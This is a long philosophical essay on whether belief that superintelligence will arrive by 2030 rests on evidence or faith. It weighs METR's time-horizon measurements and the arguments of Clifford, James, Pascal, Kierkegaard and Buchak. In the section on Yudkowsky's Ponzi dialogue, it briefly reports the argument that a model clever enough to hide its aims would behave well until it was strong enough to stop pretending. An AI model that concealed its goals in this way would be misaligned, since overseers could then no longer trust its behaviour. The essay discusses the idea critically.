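Laplace thought people should go beyond his rule when they had other relevant knowledge. He calculated that after 5,000 years of sunrises the odds on another one tomorrow were 1,826,214 to 1, but added that the odds were far greater for someone who understood what makes the sun rise. The 12 per cent likewise applies to someone who knows only that people have tried for 70 years and failed, and anyone who follows AI knows more than that.

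### A curve of longer and longer tasks

Inductive empiricists can also look at how machines have changed over those years. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff give each system a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each one. Systems succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to find each system's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. These figures are the times a person would need, and the machine is often much quicker.

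In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, so the number of doublings that separates these systems from year-long tasks is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2

Reaching year-long tasks takes 6.2 doublings, slightly fewer than separate the early GPT-4 from Opus 4.5. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 22 months, which puts year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028. METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that horizons double about every seven months. At that pace, the doublings take about 43 months and end in the summer of 2030.

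Both dates assume that 27 hours is roughly right, but measurements of long tasks are poor. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

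Errors of that size hardly affect the extrapolation. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, year-long tasks are 1.2 doublings further away, which adds a little over four months. The doubling time matters much more. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation he tried, though he could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change it. The choice of period has a larger effect. According to METR, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks also matters, since METR's older set had given 165 days for the period since 2023, compared with 131.

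The extrapolation also assumes that the pace will continue, which the measurements cannot establish. Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off, as bacteria do in a dish. Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, and the ceiling is 270 hours, a little under seven working weeks. At 27 hours, the growth rate would have fallen by only a tenth. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so nobody could detect a change that small. Yet on this curve AI systems would never reach year-long tasks. There is no sign of such a ceiling, and growth seems if anything to have accelerated recently, but anyone who rules a ceiling out is relying on a view about what drives AI progress.

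Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond that, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, in the way that degrees Celsius are equal amounts of heat. If so, exponential growth on a chart may not mean that the underlying ability is growing exponentially.

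### From year-long tasks to superintelligence

If the extrapolation holds, a system will reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 2028, which means it will complete half of the year-long software tasks in METR's set. One version of the forecast given earlier required a machine to complete 20 year-long projects from different professions, each in under nine hours. Even if the other professions were no harder for the system than software, and each attempt were independent of the others, it would have about one chance in a million of completing all 20. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed on each project about 97 per cent of the time.

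A more basic limitation is that METR grades a task by how long a person needs to do it, so a task that no person can do has no true place on the scale. A machine could have a horizon of 20,000 hours and still do nothing that skilled people couldn't do with enough time, though it might be enormously useful because it was fast and cheap. Vinge would call a fast enough system weakly superhuman, but Good's definition requires a machine to surpass the cleverest people, and time horizons cannot show that it does.

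Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train a system on such tasks by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the check succeeds, so one would expect the fastest progress on them. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

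Results from ordinary work are similarly mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff delegate to them. The agents also fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running models. Epoch AI tried six leading models on its staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

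In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, with data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. For 1 September, extrapolation from benchmarks gave the leading model a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that it is time for people to move "from being AI theorists to being AI empiricists".

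Exponential growth can close a 133-fold gap quickly. Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about 13.3 doublings, or 48 months at 3.6 months each. Accepting Naam's starting point would therefore postpone year-long tasks to late 2030, with a reliability of 80 per cent instead of 50. His more important claim is that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly than the forecasts require. He bases this on OpenAI's figures from June to October, which cover four months at one company. A forecaster who extends those months into the 2030s is extrapolating just as METR's readers do, but from a shorter record of more realistic work.

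### Past returns

Naam's wish for more empiricists is part of an older dispute about what counts as following the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked one way of appealing to evidence in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a dialogue about a financial fraud. A spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated says that everyone who invested with the company got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. He calls this an empirical fact and says that anyone who doubts the next payment is relying on theories about the owner's hidden motives. A character called the Epistemologist answers that the claim about past payments is separate from the claim about future ones, and that nobody has observed the link between them. The payments so far are what we would expect whether the owner is an honest investor earning 20 per cent a year or is paying old customers with new customers' money.

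Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. When two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence leaves their relative odds where they were. A smooth record can even count against the company. Suppose an investor starts out thinking honesty and fraud equally likely. She reckons that an honest manager has an even chance of earning 20 per cent in any given year, while a fraudster has a 90 per cent chance of managing to pay it. After five perfect years the probability of honesty is

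0.5⁵ ÷ (0.5⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.05

The spokesman and the investor agree about every payment. The record reassures him, but it alarms her because she knows how hard it is to earn 20 per cent every year.

In the dialogue, a Scientist objects that predicting more of the same still seems *more* empirical. The Epistemologist asks whether the prediction with the least theory is then that the company will keep paying to the end of the universe and beyond. The Scientist says no, because it could not keep paying after a nuclear war, for example, so he too is using theory to decide how far the pattern extends. The Epistemologist concedes that plain extrapolation is right for something like the mass of an electron, which has no known parts and for which no other evidence seems relevant. Yudkowsky is really arguing against the claim that superintelligent AI models will behave well because models have mostly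 done so thus far. A model clever enough to hide its aims would also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

Reviewers of the essay later disagreed about whether anybody argues like the spokesman. One had looked for examples and found none. Another offered *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and the first replied that Barnett and colleagues do not dismiss theory. They take the theory that AIs have alien drives, work out what misbehaviour it predicts, and compare that with what people have seen. This defence seems fair. Barnett and colleagues may have got the predictions wrong, but that is a dispute over what the theory implies, and both sides accept that its implications matter.

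The Ponzi argument also counts against people on Yudkowsky's side of the debate about superintelligence. "Time horizons have doubled every few months, so they will go on doubling" has the same form as "investors have always got their money back". So does "seventy years have passed without superintelligence, so the next ten probably will too". The two extrapolations about AI start from true records but lead to different conclusions, and calling either empirical doesn't show which deserves more weight.

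Yudkowsky suggests that a simple count of past cases is enough when there is only one defensible reference class and the new case is as similar to the old ones as they are to one another. A man's guess about when he will finish his Christmas shopping, based on when he finished in other years, easily passes this test. Laplace's rule fails it when applied to AI, because 1956 and 2012 are both defensible starting points, and next year will resemble 1957 much less than 1958 did. METR's trend does somewhat better, since each new model is similar to the one before. But the test gets harder to pass with every doubling, and a system that does a year's work unaided would be very unlike any that METR has measured.

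### Humean caution

Followers of Hume have a more careful case for doubting AI forecasts. How a superintelligence would come about and what it would do are questions of cause and effect. Hume held that only experience shows which causes have which effects, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. In his essay "Of Commerce" he warned people making plans not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset their reasoning. Probability supports him, since a chain of uncertain steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. History seems to support him too, since no blacksmith in 1450 could have foreseen the semiconductor. A Humean of this kind spreads her probabilities over a wider range of outcomes and gives more weight to tests of existing systems than to arguments about future ones, but she doesn't conclude that AI is harmless or that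 forecasting is useless.

The advice is sensible, but it justifies less scepticism than some of its supporters think. The blacksmith would also have been wrong to predict that little would change. If history shows that people are bad at foreseeing technology, that is a reason to doubt confident predictions that superintelligence is far away as well as confident predictions that it is near.

Openness to new evidence also limits how low a probability can be. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a woman gives superintelligence by 2030 a 1 per cent chance, but thinks there is a one in five chance that next year's tests will reasonably bring her to 20 per cent. That possibility alone contributes 0.2 × 20, or 4 percentage points, so her 1 per cent is too low by her own account. She must either raise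 it or explain why next year's tests are unlikely to change her estimate that much.

Hume's principle also doesn't specify how much experience is enough, or what it must be experience of. Someone who extrapolates METR's figures is reasoning from experience, because METR's staff watched the machines attempt the tasks. If only experience of superintelligence itself counts, the standard becomes strict empiricism again, and the only way to meet it is to build a superintelligence, which would be a strange policy for someone who worries that it may be dangerous.

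### Observation and theory

The philosopher John Norton has an example that helps explain why some small samples are much better evidence than others. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but she can't conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples did. The two inferences have the same form, but she trusts the one about bismuth because she knows that bismuth is an element and that samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. On Norton's view, induction depends on facts like these about the subject rather than on a general assumption that nature is uniform. This does not dissolve Hume's problem, because people learned those facts by induction too. But if Norton is right, a forecaster should look for some reason to think that AI progress is more like bismuth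 than like wax.

A recent forecast shows how much of the work such reasons can do. In November 2026 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took this as her starting point:

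1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If faster progress in methods alone has doubled the overall pace, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
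3. Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so the speed-up by now must be greater still, perhaps tenfold.

If better models then speed up research further, and the process keeps compounding, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Only the doubled pace comes from measurement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the explanation. The squaring in step 2 comes from the assumption that researchers and computers matter equally. If researchers' work counts for a quarter of the total instead of half, the exponent is four instead of two, so a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods requires a 39-fold speed-up in their work instead of a sixfold one. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which gives Cotra a check on her answer, but she has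 no comparable check on whether the process will go on compounding.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explains that the same findings made him much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research without human help, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power. This counts against the view that such shortages prevent any large speed-up, but they could still prevent a larger one later.

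An inductive empiricist can therefore believe that AI systems will do considerably longer software tasks in 2028 than they do today, because the record is good, the extrapolation is short, and no known obstacle is close. "Probable" seems a fair grade, though perhaps slightly too low. Belief in superintelligence by 2030 needs two further claims: that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to work that nobody can score automatically, and that machines which equal skilled people will go on to surpass them by a wide margin. METR's tests of judgement are so far discouraging on the first claim. Chess offers a precedent for the second, since programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. But a chess program can play millions of games against itself and get each result at once, and nobody has an equally quick way to tell whether a new theory, a new law or a new research programme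 was a good idea.

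## Deciding whether to believe beyond the evidence

The arguments and observations so far leave it open whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030. A person can suspend judgement or believe the forecast anyway. Fideists think that believing anyway is sometimes permissible, and some think it is a duty. They developed their reasons with God in mind, so each reason must be checked separately to see whether it also supports believing a claim about machines.

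### A word from French theology

"Fideism" comes from *fides*, the Latin for faith. In *The traditions of fideism*, Carroll (2008) found no use of the word before 1854, when a French priest applied it to Lamennais, a Catholic writer who held that human reason alone cannot reach genuine knowledge of God. The Protestant theologian Eugène Ménégoz seems to have coined it independently in 1879 as a name for his own view. According to Carroll, Ménégoz did not come across the Catholic use until about three decades later.

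Catholic critics used "fideism" to accuse people of relying on faith alone to establish that God exists. Ménégoz used it for a doctrine he defended, that faith saves people whatever they believe. He thought each age expresses its faith in its own language, so a Christian could give up a doctrine that science had refuted and still keep her faith. A fideist of his kind doesn't think faith consists in accepting propositions, so he has no motive to believe a forecast without evidence. The 2012 definition, that one ought to believe a claim despite little or no evidence, is much closer to what the Catholic critics meant.

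The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* starts with a definition that Alvin Plantinga discussed, "exclusive or basic reliance upon faith alone" in the search for philosophical or religious truth, together with a low opinion of reason. Strict fideists say that faith goes against reason, while moderate ones say only that it goes beyond reason, and some moderates expect to find supporting reasons later. John Bishop defends a moderate version in which a person may treat a religious claim as true when deciding what to do, provided that the evidence leaves the matter open, the choice is important and unavoidable, and both her motives and the claim are morally acceptable.

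Someone who believes superintelligence will arrive by 2030 is a strict fideist about that forecast if they think the evidence is against it, and a moderate fideist if they think the evidence is evenly balanced.

Carroll warns against defining "fideist" any more broadly. If the word meant anyone who denied that unaided reason can establish religious truths, nearly all religious thinkers would be fideists, and the label would barely distinguish one from another. It would be similarly uninformative for forecasts if it covered anyone who believed one without proof, since it would then include the astronomers who expect next year's eclipse.

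Writers often cite Tertullian, a Christian who lived in North Africa around the year 200, as an early strict fideist because of a misquotation, "I believe because it is absurd". His Latin, *credibile est, quia ineptum est*, means roughly "it is believable because it is foolish", and he was writing about the death of the Son of God, not about beliefs in general. The historian Eric Osborn, whom Carroll quotes, explains that Tertullian was answering Marcion, who denied that God had truly become human. If God is wholly unlike us, any account of his becoming human that sounds fitting leaves out either his divinity or his humanity. Tertullian therefore argued that the truth on this one point should sound foolish, whereas a strict fideist would not need an argument.

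Another religious argument more closely resembles one that people make about AI. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Catholic writers such as Montaigne answered the Protestants with newly rediscovered Greek arguments for doubting everything. They said that reason cannot settle religious questions, so nobody has good reason to become a Protestant, and Catholics should remain Catholic. But if reason cannot settle these questions, it doesn't support remaining Catholic either. People make the same mistake when they say that nobody can predict AI and therefore plan their pensions as though nothing will change.

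### Abraham and the absurd

Kierkegaard is the usual example of a philosopher who recommended believing against reason, and his best-known case is Abraham. In Genesis, God promises Abraham countless descendants through his son Isaac, then orders him to kill Isaac as a sacrifice. *Fear and Trembling* (1843), which Kierkegaard published under the name Johannes de silentio, examines what Abraham believed on the way to the sacrifice. Silentio can understand a man who gives up his son because God demands it, but not how Abraham gave Isaac up and still believed, "by virtue of the absurd", that he would keep him in this life.

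In their chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses* (ed. Eden, Moor et al., 2012), Bringsjord and colleagues read Kierkegaard as recommending belief in things that are certainly false, such as that Abraham was both obliged to kill Isaac and obliged not to.

This reading is doubtful. A woman who has promised Saturday to her mother and also to her daughter has two obligations and cannot meet both, but there is no contradiction in saying that she has them. It would be a contradiction to say that Abraham was obliged to kill Isaac and was *not* obliged to. His belief that he would keep Isaac goes against all human calculation, but it breaks no law of logic, since God could stop him or bring the boy back to life. In a later book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, another of Kierkegaard's invented authors explains that a believer "cannot believe nonsense against the understanding",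 because he would recognise it as nonsense. (The invented authors also make it hard to know what Kierkegaard himself thought.)

That later book, *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), contains reasons for thinking that evidence is no help to faith. The philosopher Robert Adams (1977), in *Kierkegaard's Arguments Against Objective Reasoning in Religion*, picked out three:

- Approximation: historical research gives only approximate results, and any chance of error is too much for someone whose eternal happiness is at stake.
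- Postponement: research never finishes, so a person who waits for its results will never commit herself completely.
- Passion: the greatest passion requires the greatest risk, so it is better for faith if the belief is improbable.

Adams thought the first argument was bad, because a person with so much at stake has more reason to choose the belief with the smallest chance of error. He took the other two more seriously. They support something like Kierkegaard's conclusion if religion requires total commitment or the greatest possible passion.

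Neither total commitment nor improbability makes sense as a requirement for believing a forecast about machines. If new tests suggest that superintelligence is ten years further off, a believer should be able to change her plans, so total commitment would be a fault. And no one would think better of an engineering forecast because it was improbable. Kierkegaard would probably have agreed, since he thought each kind of question has its own sphere. He complained that his contemporaries treated faith as an intellectual question, and treating an intellectual question as a matter of faith also confuses the two.

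### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, and he trusts Providence to protect the families on board. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

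Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. Clifford generalised this into a rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

A natural objection is that the shipowner did wrong in sending out the ship without an inspection, not in believing that she was sound. Clifford agreed that sending her out was wrong, since even a man who is certain can have a duty to inspect. But he argued, plausibly, that someone who has made up his mind, or who wants a particular answer, cannot inspect as fairly as someone in doubt. He also thought that every careless belief makes the believer more credulous and encourages other people to lie to him, which seems exaggerated. If a woman believes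 on poor evidence that her grandmother once danced with Charlie Chaplin, that does very little to make her more credulous or to encourage others to lie to her.

Clifford's rule depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. He pointed out that even a burnt child's belief that the fire will burn today goes beyond experience, and he did not require proof or perception of the event. His standard is therefore closer to inductive empiricism than to the strict kind. The ship's many safe voyages gave the shipowner some inductive evidence too. But ships wear out, so a long record of voyages is partly a reason for worry, and he avoided the inspection that would have told him more.

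Under this rule, it would be wrong for a company director to believe that superintelligence is decades away because precautions would be expensive, or for a campaigner to believe that it is two years away because this makes her work feel urgent. Both should suspend judgement where the evidence is insufficient.

Clifford thought that people could act while suspending judgement. He wrote that they often have a duty "to act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not yet justify belief, partly because acting is how they get the evidence that may justify belief later. The shipowner, for example, could have called in the carpenters without believing that his ship was rotten.

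### James's genuine option

Almost twenty years later the American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, answered Clifford. He claimed a right to believe without sufficient evidence, but only when a person faces what he called a genuine option between two hypotheses. Such an option is:

- Live, meaning that both hypotheses strike her as real possibilities. James told his Protestant audience that belief in the Mahdi, an expected Islamic redeemer, was dead for them but alive for an Arab.
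- Forced, meaning that she cannot avoid choosing. "Go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because she can stay at home.
- Momentous, meaning that the chance is unique, the stakes are high or the decision is irreversible. His example was an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole.

James added that the question must be one that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". Under this condition, he could condemn the shipowner too, because a carpenter might have settled whether the ship was sound.

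James started from the observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who suspends judgement is safe from error but gives up her chance of believing the truth. When evidence cannot settle a question, it also cannot settle which aim should come first, so her choice depends on whether she is moved more by the hope of being right or the fear of being wrong. James saw no reason why avoiding error should always come first.

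Many people now find the forecast live, and it can be momentous for someone whose plans depend on it. It is much less clear whether it is *forced*. James said that "Either accept this truth or go without it" always presents a forced option, but that formula fits every proposition, even the claim that the number of people on Earth is odd. For his argument to work, a person who declines to accept the claim must lose something she could have gained only by accepting it. He thought this was true of religion, because someone who waits for more evidence misses the benefits of faith in the meantime.

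A person can usually respond to the forecast by giving it a probability and acting on that. Suppose a student of twenty has to decide whether to spend twelve years training as a surgeon. She values the career at 100 if superintelligence does not arrive during her working life and at 20 if it does. A job she could start now is worth 60 either way. If she gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of arriving in that time, the training is worth

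0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

so she should train, and she should go on preferring it until she thinks the chance is above one half. She cannot become half a surgeon, so her choice of action is forced. Nothing forces her to believe that superintelligence will arrive, or that it won't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the general form of this objection, that James left no room for partial belief. He may have left none because he measured belief by willingness to act. He wrote that a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis believes in it to that extent. But a chemist might sensibly spend a year testing a hypothesis he thinks has a one in ten chance of being true, if it would be an important discovery.

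Bishop replies, on behalf of religious believers, that people cannot adopt the basic principles of a whole way of judging evidence by degrees. Perhaps the assumption that observed cases are a guide to unobserved ones is such a principle. If so, people on both sides of the argument about AI have already adopted it, and they use it to assess the forecast itself, which is an ordinary claim.

The forecast also fails James's further condition, because evidence bears on it and more arrives every month. A believer could answer that decisive evidence will come too late to be useful. She would be right to worry, but that is a reason to act early on the probability she has, as the student did.

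### Pascal's table

Bringsjord and colleagues name Pascal, along with Descartes and Leibniz, among the religious thinkers who found fideism "little more than wishful, irrational thinking". Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascal is one of the four philosophers whom people today most often call fideists. He said that Christians cannot prove their religion and that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but he argued for believing anyway because of the benefits of belief, not the evidence for it. A footnote to the 2012 chapter mentions his wager as a case in which such considerations might force someone into fideism, but does not discuss it further. Under the chapter's own definition, a person who believes because of the wager is a fideist. Plantinga's definition, which includes a low opinion of reason, hardly fits Pascal, because the wager relies on a calculation.

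The wager begins from the claim that reason cannot decide whether God exists. Pascal then argues that everyone has to bet, because a person who declines to believe forgoes the rewards of belief just as an atheist does. The possible results are:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Infinite gain | A finite gain or loss |
| Do not believe | Infinite loss | A finite gain |

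The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the finite result of believing if he does not. Then

expected value of believing = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

for every *p* above zero, however small. Not believing can never have a higher expected value, so Pascal recommends belief.

James thought that God might take particular pleasure in shutting out people who believed because of Pascal's wager. This criticism may be unfair, since Pascal meant the wager only as a first step towards real faith. It is also unclear whether anyone can believe something because the belief would benefit them. Pascal's advice was to behave like a believer, going to Mass and taking holy water, until belief followed. That may well work for some people, though many critics find it self-deceptive.

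A more serious objection is that the table leaves out other possible gods, some of whom might reward different beliefs or even prefer honest doubters. Every way of life that might earn an infinite reward then has an infinite expected value, so the calculation cannot rank them. Going to Mass only if a coin lands heads also has an infinite expected value, because halving the chance of an infinite reward still leaves its expected value infinite. The philosopher Joshua Golding avoids these ties by treating the value of a good relationship with God as finite, though higher in kind than any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that values that differ in kind may have no common scale, and that expected values cannot be compared without one.

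In Pascal's table, God rewards belief, which makes the table difficult to adapt to superintelligence. A superintelligence that cured every disease would presumably cure sceptics too, and one that killed everybody would not spare the people who had expected it. People could benefit from *preparing* for superintelligence, but a probability is enough for that.

In 2010 Roko, a member of the internet forum LessWrong, described a future superintelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help create it. The many-gods objection applies here, because one can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes those who did help. Without a reason to expect one machine more than the other, the threats give no guidance about whether to help.

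### Acting on one chance in a hundred

When the stakes are finite, a wager on superintelligence depends on the actual probabilities and on what must be given up. Some commentators on Chalmers's argument for superintelligence suggested that people should think about nuclear war, the environment or the internet instead. Chalmers answered that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that the hundred might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge this without first doing a good deal of the thinking.

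His figures are easy to check roughly. Suppose each of the hundred costs $200,000 a year and they work for ten years, which makes $200 million in all. Suppose superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of arriving, and their work then has one chance in a thousand of making the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. The chance that the money makes that difference is one in 100,000. It is well spent if the difference is worth more than

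$200 million × 100,000 = $20 trillion

which is less than a fifth of what the world produces in a year. If the bad outcome is anything like the end of civilisation, the hundred researchers are cheap.

A woman who accepts this calculation thinks superintelligence has only a 1 per cent chance. If she believes anything about whether it will arrive this century, she believes it won't. She should still pay the salaries, just as she insures her house against a fire she doesn't expect.

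The calculation has limits. If a one-in-a-trillion chance were enough, she would also have to pay for every other scheme whose inventor promised a large enough benefit. Somebody could also always imagine an equally improbable way for the researchers to make things worse. One per cent is far above that level, but the estimate still needs support other than the importance of the event.

High stakes may even make a belief harder to justify. In *Kierkegaard on the Relationship between Practical and Epistemic Reasons for Belief*, Quanbeck describes two leading accounts of how practical matters affect what we ought to believe. On the first, the stakes help determine whether the evidence justifies a belief. A man who means to sell his house because he believes superintelligence is coming would then need better evidence than one who only mentions it in conversation. On the second, practical reasons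 for belief are a separate kind, and they affect what we ought to believe only by conflicting with what the evidence supports. High stakes don't make superintelligence more likely to arrive on either account. Quanbeck finds a third view in Kierkegaard.

### Faith as a decision to stop looking

In *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak treats faith as a way of acting. For her, a person has faith in a claim when she takes a risk on its being true and is willing to commit to it without first looking for more evidence. A man who asks a friend to watch his wife while he is away does not have faith in her, even if he is fairly sure she is faithful.

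In 1967 the statistician Good proved that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides, which makes declining evidence look irrational. Buchak replies that a rational person may be more cautious about risk than maximising expected value allows, and that for such a person looking can be worse than not looking.

An example shows how this can happen. A programmer can join a start-up whose shares will be worth 100 to her if superintelligence arrives by 2040 and nothing if it doesn't, or she can stay in a job worth 60 either way. She gives superintelligence by 2040 a probability of 0.9. She could read a free study first, and in 100 cases like hers it would turn out as follows:

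| | Superintelligence arrives by 2040 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging study | 81 | 5 |
| Discouraging study | 9 | 5 |

Even after a discouraging study, the chance of superintelligence is 9 in 14, or 64 per cent. If she maximises expected value, joining is then worth 64, which is still more than 60. The study would not change her decision, so she expects to get 90 whether she reads it or not.

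Now suppose that she is cautious, and weights each gain over the worst possible result by the square of its probability. Joining at once is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. After a discouraging study it would be worth only (9/14)² × 100, or about 41, so she would stay in her job. If she plans to read first, she therefore has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least 60 and an 81 per cent chance of getting the full 100. That plan is worth

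0.95² × 60 + 0.81² × 40 ≈ 80.4

which is slightly less than 81, so she prefers to commit herself without reading.

Critics can reply that the study is harmful only because of how she would react to it, and that reading it would do her no harm if she could still join afterwards. Those who think rational people maximise expected value will say her caution is the mistake. But plenty of sensible people are cautious in this way, and some of them do abandon good plans at the first discouraging news.

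The programmer's choice depended on how confident she already was in the forecast. If she had given superintelligence an even chance, joining would have been worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, and she would have stayed where she was. Faith in Buchak's sense can keep a confident person to her plan, but it doesn't raise the probability of anything, and it gives someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced no reason to start believing. It can also be irrational. Clifford's shipowner had this kind of faith in his ship, since he took a risk on it without seeking more evidence. His faith was irrational because an inspection might have been nearly decisive, and the emigrants, not he, would drown if the ship sank.

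### The confident founder

James also described cases in which "faith in a fact can help create the fact". A man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will be friendlier, and so is more likely to be liked. A few bandits can rob a train full of fairly brave passengers, because the bandits count on one another, while each passenger expects that if he resists he will be shot before anyone backs him up. James thought that if the passengers all believed the others would rise with them, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

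In his comment in Eden and colleagues' volume, Vinge similarly defended the people who build new technology. He wrote that some of them may be "somewhat fideistic" and that this is fine. Without a little fideism, he argued, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but the world would lose many wonderful innovations or have to wait for them.

Unlike the passengers' trust in one another, the confidence of an AI company's founder may improve her chances without making success probable. Suppose that passengers who trust one another overpower the bandits nine times out of ten. Once they all have the belief, it is well supported, and even Clifford would have little reason to object. Now suppose that the founder has a 2 per cent chance of building a superintelligence if she doubts herself and a 5 per cent chance if she is sure of success. Her confidence more than doubles her chances, but it is still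 misplaced 19 times out of 20. An investor who backs a hundred such founders may be glad that they are all confident, but he should expect about 95 of them to fail. This fits what Vinge said, since he accepted the extra failures for the sake of the innovations. The better odds give the founder a reason to *be* confident, if she can manage it, but they don't make her belief probable. She might also get much of the benefit from determination alone, as a runner can train hard for a race that she thinks she has one chance in five of winning.

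An onlooker has even less reason to share the founder's belief. Suppose he reads an interview in which she is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. If people who lack such certainty seldom start AI companies, and investors abandon founders who voice doubts, then founders will sound certain whether or not superintelligence is near, and her certainty isn't evidence either way. He can allow for the small effect of her confidence on her own company's chances, which is three percentage points in this example.

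The onlooker may have other grounds for trusting the forecaster. She may have seen unpublished results, or her earlier forecasts may have come true. Either would be evidence, and would be just as good if she had been hesitant in the interview. If many investors share her faith, their money will pay for researchers and computers, which does make the forecast more probable. But the onlooker can take that money into account without sharing their faith, and his own belief does almost nothing to bring the machines closer.

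James's defence also assumes that the believer wants the thing she believes in, but many people who expect superintelligence fear it. If enough people believe a warning that it will be built and will kill everyone, they may stop it from being built, and their belief will have helped make itself false. Someone who gives that warning does not need faith in it and should hope it is wrong.

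## Telling whether a believer is a fideist

Anyone who says "I know the evidence is weak, but I believe it anyway" is plainly a fideist about that belief. Few people talk about superintelligence this way. Most who expect it think they have good reasons, so Bringsjord and colleagues needed an argument to show that these believers are still fideists.

### The argument by elimination

Their argument runs:

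1. Anyone who believes in an unseen future event does so on a rationalist, an empiricist or a fideist basis.
2. The main argument for the Singularity does not meet the rationalist standard.
3. It does not meet the empiricist standard either.

Therefore people who believe in the Singularity are fideists.

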